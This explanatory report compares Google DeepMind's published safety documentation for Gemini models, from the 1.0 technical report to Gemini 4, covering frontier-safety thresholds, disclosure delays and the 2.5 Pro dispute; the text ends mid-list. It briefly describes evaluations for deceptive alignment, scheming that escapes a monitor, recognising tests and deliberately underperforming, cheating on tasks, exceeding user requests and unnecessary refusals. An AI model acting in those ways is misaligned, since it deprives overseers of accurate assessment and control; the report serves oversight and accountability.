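# Google DeepMind's Gemini safety documentation compared, from the 1.0 technical report to Gemini 4

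## The documents Google DeepMind publishes and the terms they use

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini family of general-purpose AI models, which Google offers through the Gemini app, its search engine and an interface for software developers. When the company releases a model, it also publishes documents on how it tested the model and what it concluded about the risks. Some tests cover everyday harms, such as hate speech or bad medical advice. Others check whether the model could cause rarer and far larger harms by helping someone build a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or by escaping its operators' control.

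Page counts are a poor measure of how much a reader can learn from these documents about a Gemini model's dangers, and of whether that amount has grown or shrunk since the first models. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship of autumn 2026, the newsletter author thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report. Thezvi welcomes the length but complains that the scores often come with "no way to tell what they meant".

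### Kinds of document

A technical report covers a whole model family, and Google has issued one each for Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens these reports to academic papers on a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark scores. Safety is one of many subjects they cover. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company planned in May 2025 to publish one report per family, with the next to follow the general availability of the 2.5 series, when Google offers a model as a finished product rather than a preview.

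Model cards are much shorter, and most cover a single model. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation, meant to give "essential information", including known limitations, safeguards and safety performance. A typical card, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), covers architecture and inputs, training data, hardware, distribution, benchmark scores, intended uses and content-safety results, with a table of results on severe risks on the last page.

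Google makes the cards harder to use by revising them after publication, sometimes substantially, and by writing some as supplements to others. The May 2025 version of the 2.5 Pro Preview card added a second model and renamed the first, so citations of the card need to include its date. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's known limitations, acceptable uses and evaluation approach, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* only refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

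The amount of severe-risk material in the cards has also varied. For the 2.5 models, Google put definitions, test descriptions and results in the card itself. For Gemini 3 Pro, it cut this down to a five-row table and moved the rest into a new kind of document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), or FSF report. The 25-page report gives the threshold, verdict, methods, results and a summary of outside testers' findings for each area of risk. Its appendices cover the test software and signs that the model had detected it was being tested. Google DeepMind says on its safety page that such reports contain "full results" and the cards contain summaries. A short card from late 2025 therefore need not mean less disclosure than a long one from that summer, and the comparison has to include the report as well.

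Google DeepMind broadened the format again in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report has a long section on frontier safety, the company's term for severe risks from its most capable models, and also covers training, monitoring after launch and a trusted access programme.

Some of the methods are not described in any of these documents. The Gemini 3 Pro card links to a separate evaluation-methodology page, but from the section on performance benchmarks, not the sections on safety. The FSF report cites research papers for the design of several dangerous-capability tests: Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) for hacking, Phuong and colleagues (2025) for stealth and for a model's awareness of its own situation, and Wijk and colleagues (2024) for AI research tasks. Checking one row of the card's table may therefore require the card, the FSF report, a paper and the policy that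 defines the threshold.

### From a test result to a verdict

That policy is the Frontier Safety Framework, or FSF. Its latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets out which capabilities Google DeepMind looks for, when it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The FSF contains no test results.

The work starts with a threat model, which describes the steps by which a model, or someone using it, could do severe harm. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. They split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, asked one or two specialists what each phase cost, and estimated how much of it AI might automate. They did not attempt this calculation for the risks of automated AI research, because there are no past cases to draw on.

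The company derives a critical capability level (CCL) from the threat model. A CCL is the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of those paths if nobody had added safeguards. The CCL for hacking, "Cyber uplift level 1", describes a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The company gives no figure for "sufficient" or "severe". Uplift means the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it, and Google DeepMind specifies in a footnote that the comparison is with a world without generative AI. Its tests approximate that world in different ways. Experts probing for weapons knowledge compare the model's answers with what is available on the web, while the persuasion study compares people who talk to the model with people who read flashcards.

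Google DeepMind calls the tests early-warning evaluations. It runs them before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip them for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It fully assesses later versions of the same model only if their capabilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Testers try to give the model suitable tools, computing time and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act in steps), because without them it may look weaker than the products people will build with it.

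For each CCL the company also sets a lower alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches the CCL. This relies on what Google DeepMind calls an approximate continuity assumption. Suppose capability were a single quantity, with the CCL at *C*, the alert threshold at *A*, and *g* as the most that capability can grow between two rounds of testing. If a model tests below *A* and *C* − *A* is at least *g*, no successor will exceed *C* before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company must widen the gap or test more often, and it reserves the right to do either.

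In the May 2025 card, Google DeepMind described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs, but the glossary of the 2026 Framework places them "marginally earlier". Without figures for these distances, an outsider cannot tell whether the thresholds moved or only their description changed. If the thresholds did move, the argument from continuity now holds only for smaller amounts of progress between tests.

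When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines it more closely, with internal and external experts as needed, and prepares a response plan. The plan will usually involve safeguards. Under the 2026 version, it may instead include resetting the alert threshold if the experts judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. There is a fair case for resetting a threshold that models reach far too early, but it means that "alert threshold reached" may refer to different thresholds for two successive models.

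Gemini 3 Pro's hacking evaluation illustrates the process from alert to verdict. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and crossed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then turned to 13 newer, more realistic challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish, and the model completed none. After its cybersecurity experts reviewed the evidence, the company recorded the verdict "CCL not reached" but kept safeguards in place. No score on the original 12 challenges could have produced that verdict alone. It depended on the second test, which was still preliminary, and on the experts' interpretation of the results.

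Every verdict involves judgement of this kind. Google DeepMind calls its decision on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks "holistic" and "expert-led", and it acknowledges in the Framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective. That is a sensible admission about a young science, but readers see the experts' conclusion and seldom their disagreements. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines such documents from four developers and notes that the evidence most important to a decision can stay inside the organisation that produced it.

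Some CCL evaluations end with a result other than "reached" or "not reached". If the company "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a CCL, it records this and applies safeguards accordingly. In August 2025 it left the CBRN verdict on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think open, with the entry "More evaluation needed".

Google DeepMind can still release a model after a "reached" finding, but it must first write a safety case, an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it. The company may consider whether other developers already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. This reasoning about marginal risk is hard to fault, but it makes the acceptability of a Gemini model depend partly on how weak other developers' safeguards are.

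### Four versions of the Framework

Google DeepMind has rewritten the Framework three times, and it judges each model by the version in force at the time.

| Version | Date | Change that bears on later documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 May 2024 | Introduced the CCLs |
| 2 | 4 February 2025 | Covered deceptive alignment as well as misuse |
| 3 | 22 September 2025 | Added a CCL for harmful manipulation; reworded CCLs around expected harm |
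| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added tracked capability levels |

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* lists misuse and deceptive alignment as subjects of the second version. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model hides aims its operators would not accept. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adds a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company still labels this CCL exploratory.

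Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe the rewording in version 3 as a sharpening meant to single out the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The rewording also makes model generations harder to compare. Version 2 based the CBRN threshold on a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, while version 3 bases it on additional expected harm in a set of reference scenarios. Version 3 also has no counterpart to the separate CCL for autonomous hacking, which Google DeepMind still reported on for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Two models with the verdict "not reached" may therefore have been judged against different thresholds, and the wording matters most for the CBRN verdicts.

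Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), which mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. The second is taken almost word for word from "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", an exploratory CCL in version 3. It has moved down from critical to tracked but has stricter requirements in practice. Version 3 had no rule for accepting or rejecting the risk at that level, whereas a model that reaches the TCL must undergo periodic assessments of the risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from Google's own internal use. The Framework no longer includes a second, higher instrumental-reasoning level, which covered models whose scheming would escape a monitor reading their output.

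### What counts as depth

The depth of a published result depends on whether Google described the method, gave a number and stated the threshold that the number has to stay under, whether there is a baseline to compare the number with, and whether anyone outside the company took part. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's grading of AI developers, uses similar criteria: the test environment and how testers drew out the model's abilities, benchmarks with baselines, and quantitative metrics. The criteria here also include thresholds and outside participation, because a precise number may not be enough for a reader to check Google's conclusion.

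In the Gemini 3 Pro report, for example, Google DeepMind charts the model's scores on AI research tasks against a human-written solution, with confidence intervals. It then describes the total as "substantially below the alert threshold" without giving the threshold, so readers can see the scores but can't check how far below it the total is.

In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind explains that it withholds details of its CBRN threat models to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, and few people would want the questions and model answers published. But it hardly justifies withholding the alert threshold on a set of research-engineering tasks, because knowing it would be of little use to an attacker.

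Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools and higher step limits in the hacking tests than it had given earlier models, and warns that the results are therefore not strictly comparable. It says it did this because measuring the newest model accurately matters more than keeping the series consistent. That is probably the right priority for safety, but part of any rise in scores from one generation to the next may come from the test set-up.

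External testing is stronger evidence when readers know who the testers were and which version of the model they tested, and can read the findings in the testers' own words. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind mostly refers to "third party evaluator(s)" and summarises their findings itself. They tested an earlier version of the model, similar to the released one.

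## What was published for each Gemini generation, and when

On the day it announced Gemini 1.0, Google published a technical report that covered safety among other subjects. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model became available to the public, and the technical report 84 days after. Since Gemini 3 Pro, Google has usually published the card with the model, but it has written few long documents on severe risks to accompany the cards.

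Gemini's Pro models are larger than its Flash models, which are faster and cheaper. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer before answering.

| Model | First access outside Google | First safety document | Delay | Longer document covering the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | Technical report, same day | None | The same report |
| 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | Technical report, same day | None | The same report |
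| 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | Card, by 15 April 2025 | Up to 125 days | 2.5 technical report, 17 June 2025 |
| 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days | 2.5 technical report, 17 June 2025 |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Card, same day | None | None of its own |
| 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card (8 pages), same day | None | FSF report (25 pages), November 2025 |
| 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Card, same day | None | None by 29 July 2026 |
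| 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Card, same day | None | None by 29 July 2026 |
| 3.5 to 3.8 Flash | May to September 2026 | Cards, 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026 | Same month | One promised, for 3.7 Flash |
| 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, restricted | Card (14 pages), by 13 October 2026 | Up to 13 days | Safety & Security Report (217 pages), October 2026 |

Most of the card dates come from Google DeepMind's index, which does not reliably show when a card was first published or last edited. Its date column is headed "Published or updated date", and every dated Gemini entry is marked as updated. The 2.5 Pro card, for example, is dated 27 June 2025, ten weeks after its first version. Google may therefore have published the 2.0 Flash and Argon cards earlier than the index dates. Google also seems to make small edits without changing the date. An August copy of Google DeepMind's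 *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists agentic workflows, coding and enterprise work as uses of the model. Google DeepMind had added complex video reasoning by early September, but the card's index date is still 13 August.

The starting date is open to argument too. Google first offered 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and made it generally available on 17 June, the day it published the technical report. The report was on time if counted from general availability, but it makes more sense to count from March, because calling a model experimental doesn't limit what the public can do with it. Argon is a harder case because its first users, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, were trusted cyber defenders, who are unlikely to misuse it, and Google had published the card by mid-October, when it opened the model to more people.

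### Gemini 1.0 and 1.5: everything in one report

For the first two generations, Google described the model's design, benchmark scores and safety tests in a single technical report, with the model card as an appendix. Readers could look up what a safety score referred to in the same document.

A drawback of the long format is that Google keeps adding to it. Google reissued the 1.5 report in May 2024 to cover 1.5 Flash, so two people who cite "the Gemini 1.5 report" may mean different texts. The version matters a good deal for severe risks, because Google did not introduce its critical capability levels (CCLs) until May 2024. As first published, neither report could include assessments against them, so neither had the "reached" and "not reached" entries found in later cards.

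One report per model was also easier to manage when Google released models more slowly. It announced 1.5 Pro 71 days after 1.0. In the summer of 2026, the cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash came out 23 days apart, and the card for 3.8 Flash followed 20 days later. Nobody could reasonably expect a paper-length report every three weeks on a model that differs only somewhat from the last one.

### Gemini 2.0 and 2.5: a card first and a report later

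Google wrote no technical report for Gemini 2.0 alone. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) groups 2.0 Flash and the even cheaper 2.0 Flash-Lite with 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash in a "Gemini 2.X" family. The public had been using 2.0 Flash for 188 days when that report came out. The May 2025 version of the 2.5 Pro model card links its citations on model architecture to the back pages of the 1.5 report, presumably because that was the newest report Google DeepMind had.

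Google published even less on Gemini 2.0 Pro. It released the model only as an experimental version, according to a note under the index, which has no card for it. The technical report doesn't include it among its four models either. Yet in the 2.5 Pro card, Google DeepMind explained that its test results for the 2.0 generation had made it fairly sure the 2.5 models would stay below the CCLs. It published the 2.0 Pro results in the same card for comparison. Outsiders could therefore check the reasoning that had helped to clear 2.5 Pro only after that model was released, when its card came out.

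The three-week wait for the 2.5 Pro card drew public criticism. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics were accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made to governments. In the card's first version, dated 16 April, Google DeepMind said it would regularly publish additional reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, "including one coming soon". By 9 May it had removed that sentence, and the card had a section on severe risks starting on page 8, so Google seems to have decided to put the material there instead. Its first separate report of this kind, on Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November, seven months after the announcement.

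Google had promised to publish the technical report after general availability, and did. The order of publication still mattered to anyone deciding in April or May whether to build on 2.5 Pro, because Google was still rewriting the model card, which compared the model's content safety only with that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, two generations back. The technical report later compared the 2.5 family with both the 2.0 and 1.5 models.

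Google DeepMind released Deep Think in August with its own model card. For more detail, it referred readers to the 2.5 technical report, published six weeks earlier, which it described as covering the 2.5 models "that are generally available". Readers therefore had to rely on the card for Deep Think's severe-risk tests, and Google did not reach a conclusion on CBRN risk there.

Google DeepMind settled the question three months later, in the FSF report for Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Deep Think was already in use, but Google published this important finding in a report on a different model. The index still dates the Deep Think card 1 August 2025, which suggests that Google never added the finding to it. Someone who looks up Deep Think by name will probably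 think the question is still open.

### Gemini 3 Pro: a card with a safety report beside it

The eight-page Gemini 3 Pro card covers severe risks in one page and content safety in about two and a half. Most of the first five pages of the 25-page FSF report explain how Google DeepMind identifies risks and models threats. The report then repeats the card's table and covers each risk area in turn. CBRN risks take up one row in the card and about three pages in the report.

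Some of the added detail changes how to read the table. Google ran its full set of CBRN evaluations on an earlier, similar version of the model, and only limited additional tests on the final one. It also retired several hacking evaluations reported in previous cards because, according to a footnote, they added little to its main benchmark. Someone who read only the card would assume that the CBRN verdict rested on full tests of the released model, and would not know why the older hacking results were missing.

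The new arrangement covers only severe risks at length. A technical report can cover both severe risks and everyday harms, but the FSF report leaves out everyday harms, and Google seems to have written no technical report for Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. The architecture citations in the Gemini 3 Pro card link to the technical report for 2.5. The two and a half pages in the card are therefore most of the available documentation on how Gemini 3 Pro handles hate speech or medical advice.

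Google wrote in the card that it included more essential information than earlier cards had. This is true of training data. The May 2025 card for 2.5 Pro described the data in a few general phrases, while the Gemini 3 Pro card names web crawlers, licensed data, data from users of Google products and AI-generated data as sources. The newer card has less information about how Google decided to release the model. The May card named Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions, and reported "assurance evaluations", tests by staff outside the development team who kept their prompts hidden from the model's developers. The November card includes neither. In it, Google mentions red-teaming by specialists from outside the development team, and ethics and safety reviews before release, but doesn't say who carried out the reviews.

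Google also published less about Deep Think. In the 2.5 generation, Deep Think had its own model card and CBRN verdict. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google made it an optional setting of the main model and covered its severe-risk tests in one sentence of the card, which says the results were "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". That may well be true, but a few figures would have been useful, because longer reasoning tends to make a model more capable and the earlier Deep Think was the model for which Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the CBRN threshold.

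### Later Gemini 3 models: cards that refer to other cards

On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page offered one safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro. The index lists ten more Gemini model cards dated between that model's launch and the end of July. Several are for image or audio models, for which a 25-page report on severe risks would be excessive. But one is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind described in February 2026 as its most advanced model for complex tasks. For detail on severe risks, Google referred readers of that card to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which predates 3.1 Pro.

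For that report, Google ran the CBRN evaluations on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and also drew on preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which participants had used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader who follows the reference from the 3.1 Pro card may therefore find evidence about a model two releases older.

The cards for the Flash models refer to one another in the same way. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and in the 3.7 card it sends readers to the 3.6 card under nine headings:

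- architecture
- training data
- data processing
- hardware
- software
- further known limitations
- acceptable use
- the approach to safety evaluation
- the safety policies themselves

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) states that the model was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. That line of models began with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google says is not a modification of any earlier model.

This does little harm for architecture or hardware, and it saves readers some repetition, but it is more of a nuisance for safety. In the 3.7 Flash card, Google reports that violations of its safety policies in text answers rose by 1.17 percentage points compared with 3.6 Flash, but the reader has to open another card to find out which policies those are. Google revises its cards, so that other card may have changed since August.

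Google publishes most content-safety results as a change from an earlier model: 2.5 Pro against 1.5 Pro, 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro, 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash. Google warns that results in one card are not directly comparable with those in another because it keeps revising the tests, so adding up the changes would not reliably show how far the family has improved since 1.5. The baseline can also be unclear within a single card. In the 3.7 Flash table, the column heading gives 3.6 Flash as the comparison, but a footnote to the row on tone refers to Gemini 3 Flash. The footnote is probably left over from an older card.

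For Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash, Google went further and inferred much of the severe-risk assessment from a stronger model in the same family. If the stronger model is below the CCL in one area of risk, and the weaker model is no more capable in that area, then the weaker model is also below the CCL and doesn't need to be tested. This comparison has to hold in each area separately, so it isn't enough for the weaker model to be less capable on average.

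The clearest example of partial retesting is in the May 2025 card for 2.5 Pro, which covers two versions of the model. Google DeepMind had tested the March version in every area, and it had reached an alert threshold only in hacking. For the May version, Google DeepMind repeated some of the hacking tests and entered "N/A" for the rest. The May version solved 22 of the 48 challenges in the main hacking benchmark, and the March version solved 21. Partial retesting seems sensible here, and readers can easily see which results Google measured and which it assumed.

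Larger steps between models make the assumption less safe. Google reports that 3.7 Flash did better than the larger 3.1 Pro in tests of situational awareness, which measure how well a model understands its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. A smaller model can therefore be stronger in some areas that matter. Capabilities also do not all rise together. From 3.6 to 3.7 Flash, the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of general agent ability, rose from 5.4 to 14.9 per cent, while the score for reading complex charts without tools fell from 85.2 to 84.5 per cent.

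In April 2025, a Google spokesperson said that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, feared Google would stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. How often Google publishes a fuller report also depends on what it counts as a family. The Gemini 3 family runs from 3 Pro in November 2025 to at least 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and the models changed enough in those nine months to alter Google's own findings.

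Google tested 3.7 Flash directly and found that it had reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL, but not the CCL itself. Gemini 3 Pro, which is larger and nine months older, had not reached its alert threshold. The two thresholds may differ because Google updated the Framework in between, but Google would have missed the alert if it had relied on Gemini 3 Pro's result.

The 3.7 Flash card is better in this respect than a card that relies on a sibling model. It gives seven separate verdicts, two against tracked capability levels (TCLs) and five against CCLs, but no severe-risk scores. The Gemini 3 Pro card gave the number of hacking challenges solved, while the 3.7 Flash card says only that the model "reaches the alert threshold for this CCL, but not the CCL". The CBRN verdict rests partly on "modest average red-teaming scores", also without a figure. Google evidently meant to supply the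 figures elsewhere, because it ends the card by saying that an FSF report for Gemini 3.7 "will be published shortly". It is unclear whether that report ever came out. Google released 3.8 Flash less than three weeks after the date on the 3.7 card.

### Gemini 4: a much longer report

Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro for 2026 but went on to Gemini 4 instead, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Argon was therefore Google's first new flagship since 3.1 Pro in February. Google released it first to members of the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners access to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on the model to a general audience on 13 October, the date on the model card.

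Google changed the title of the "FSF report" for Argon, so anyone searching for that name could easily miss it. The assessment under the Framework is now the third section of the *Safety & Security Report*. The first part of that report has the following structure.

| Part of the Argon report | Starts on page |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | 5 |
| Training, safeguards, monitoring and trusted access | 8 |
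| Overview of the Framework assessment, including outside testing | 13 |
| CBRN | 21 |
| Cybersecurity | 33 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 |
| Safeguards against misuse, including resistance to jailbreaks | 55 |
| Loss of control: results against CCLs and TCLs | 63 |
| Automation of AI research inside Google DeepMind | 74 |
| Overall assessment of loss-of-control risk | 79 |
| Alignment assessment | 90 |

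The CBRN part has about twelve pages, four times as many as in the Gemini 3 Pro report, and the harmful manipulation part has about fifteen. Google also moved some subjects to more useful places. An appendix to the Gemini 3 Pro report covered signs that the model had noticed it was being tested. For Argon, the CBRN part has its own subsection on whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly in them, placed just before the verdict that such behaviour might affect.

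Three of the assessments are new, as thezvi notes. One covers how far AI has automated machine-learning research within Google DeepMind, another the overall risk that people lose control of the models, and the third how Argon tends to behave, such as whether it cheats on tasks or does more than its users asked. In the loss-of-control assessment, Google also includes a three-page list of its key assumptions. The list makes it easier to dispute specific points, which the table in a card hardly allows.

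The 14-page card is still a summary. According to thezvi, it reports the results of red-teaming only by stating that they "satisfied required launch thresholds". Its short section on severe risks is more worrying than those in earlier cards and includes the main warning: Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCL for cyberattacks, the CCL for biological information and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

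The Argon report is longer, at 217 pages, but it still has a problem with baselines. thezvi objects that Google compares Argon sometimes with 3.8 Flash and sometimes with 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever comparison favors Argon, and says the clearest case is the scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some of the switches may have innocent reasons, since 3.1 Pro was the previous flagship and 3.8 Flash the most recent model. But Google had room to print both comparisons every time, which would have avoided the suspicion.

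Google announced a second Gemini 4 model, Carbon, on 28 October. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model* reports that it too went first to a select group of cyber defenders. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Google opened it to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan about two weeks later. The card index had no card for Carbon when Google made its 5 November entry. Argon's card is dated close to its wider release rather than its restricted one, so the absence of a Carbon card at that point may only mean that Google treated the two models alike.

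In the meantime, the safety information on Carbon came from Google's announcement. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon's safeguards build on those of Argon, and that Google measured many of Carbon's improvements against Argon. For example, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims and set off almost 80 per cent fewer alerts for serious misbehaviour during coding work with Google's teams. It is hard to know how reassuring the second figure is without the number of alerts Argon set off.

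Argon's safeguards may be a good starting point for Carbon, but Argon's severe-risk results can't replace testing Carbon itself. Results for a stronger model can be applied to a weaker one, but Carbon is better than Argon at finding and exploiting security flaws. Google had already been unable to rule out that Argon was close to a critical level in that area.

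## What Google promised to publish, and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google has made three sets of voluntary commitments to publish information about the capabilities and risks of its models. None specifies when a report is due or how long it must be. It was therefore debatable in 2025 whether Google had broken its word by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days before publishing the model card. A California law in force since January 2026 does set a deadline, but it gives developers considerable freedom over how much to disclose.

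### The voluntary commitments

Google was among the companies that made commitments at a White House meeting in July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include:

- the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities if it can responsibly disclose them
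- limitations that affect what the model is suitable for
- the model's effects on society, such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave

The White House commitment is the most specific of Google's promises about content, but a company could satisfy it with a paragraph on each item or with fifty pages. The White House text also sets no deadline, although two passages suggest that the report should come out with the model. The introduction describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and treats publishing test results as part of that duty. The commitment itself is based on the idea that users should understand the known limits of the systems they use, and a report published three weeks after release does little for people who have been using the model since then.

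In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Google committed to follow. Under the code, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases" and keep them up to date. The suggested contents are only examples, and they resemble the White House list with risks to human rights added. The code sets no deadline or length for the reports.

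Google and 15 other companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Paragraph VII also commits them to telling the public how they assess and manage risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks.

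The Seoul text sets a deadline only for a general safety framework, which was due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind met that deadline with the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024, and published the second version days before the summit.

Google DeepMind does not promise in the FSF to publish results for individual models. The disclosure clause in version 3.1 is mainly about governments. If a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, which may include test results and plans for safeguards. The company "may also consider" informing other organisations. A model that reaches a CCL but has adequate safeguards would not trigger the clause. Versions 2 and 3 have nearly the same clause,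 while in version 1 the company wrote only that it was exploring when to alert outside bodies. The FSF reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon therefore go beyond what Google DeepMind promises in the Framework.

### From the March release to the June report

Google released 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that no model card had appeared. The spokesperson had also not answered their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

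Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental, and that it intended to publish one at general availability. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to this order in comments to Fortune, arguing that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and look into its safety later.

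Google published the card on 16 April, two months before general availability, so it did better than the plan Doshi had described. But the card was thin. Compared with the White House list, it had the following contents:

| What the White House text asks for | What Google put in the first card |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Five automated results, given as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | A mention that Google runs them, with no results |
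| Significant limitations | General weaknesses such as hallucination, plus unnecessary refusals and a "preachy" tone |
| Effects on society, such as bias | No discussion |
| Results of adversarial testing | None; Google listed human and automated red-teaming among its methods |

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported the next day that a Google spokesperson had called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He said information might be missing because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had decided to hold back the results until every user had access to the model.

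There is little evidence for the first explanation. Google wrote in the card that it had done a range of evaluations and red-teaming before release, and that its Responsibility and Safety Council had made the release decisions. But without dates or results for the dangerous-capability tests, outsiders could not verify Google's account. The second explanation is close to what Doshi had said about the card.

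On 22 April, in its account of how it follows the G7 code, Google (2025) stated that the results of red-teaming and other tests "can be found in technical reports and model cards". But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model it offered, had no technical report yet, and its model card had no red-teaming results. When asked how often it updates such documents, Google answered that it publishes them "regularly".

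By 9 May, Google had added severe-risk results to the model card, which filled the largest gap, and it published the technical report on 17 June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) dates the technical report to late June, "months after the full version was released". That is unfair to Google, which published the report on the day the model became generally available.

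### Two promises in the April card

In the first card, Google promised one detailed technical report "per model family's release" and separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences". It kept the first promise for the 2.5 models but seems to have dropped the practice with Gemini 3. What Google meant by "family" is also unclear, because it called 2.5 Pro "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series" in the same card.

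Google never published a separate dangerous-capability report on 2.5 Pro. Adding the results to the card was a reasonable substitute, since most readers care more about the results than about which document contains them. Google has done less well at keeping its promise of regular reports. The only two certain to have appeared, on Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, came eleven months apart.

### The lawmakers' letter

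The dispute reached the British Parliament that summer. Asked to assess Google's compliance over 2.5 Pro, the minister Feryal Clark replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by the Seoul commitments. She added that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

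At the end of August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) published it. The signatories based their main charge on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, about outside involvement, and called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also criticised the delay and the first card's lack of detail about external evaluations. As Nolan reports, they asked Google to:

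- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible
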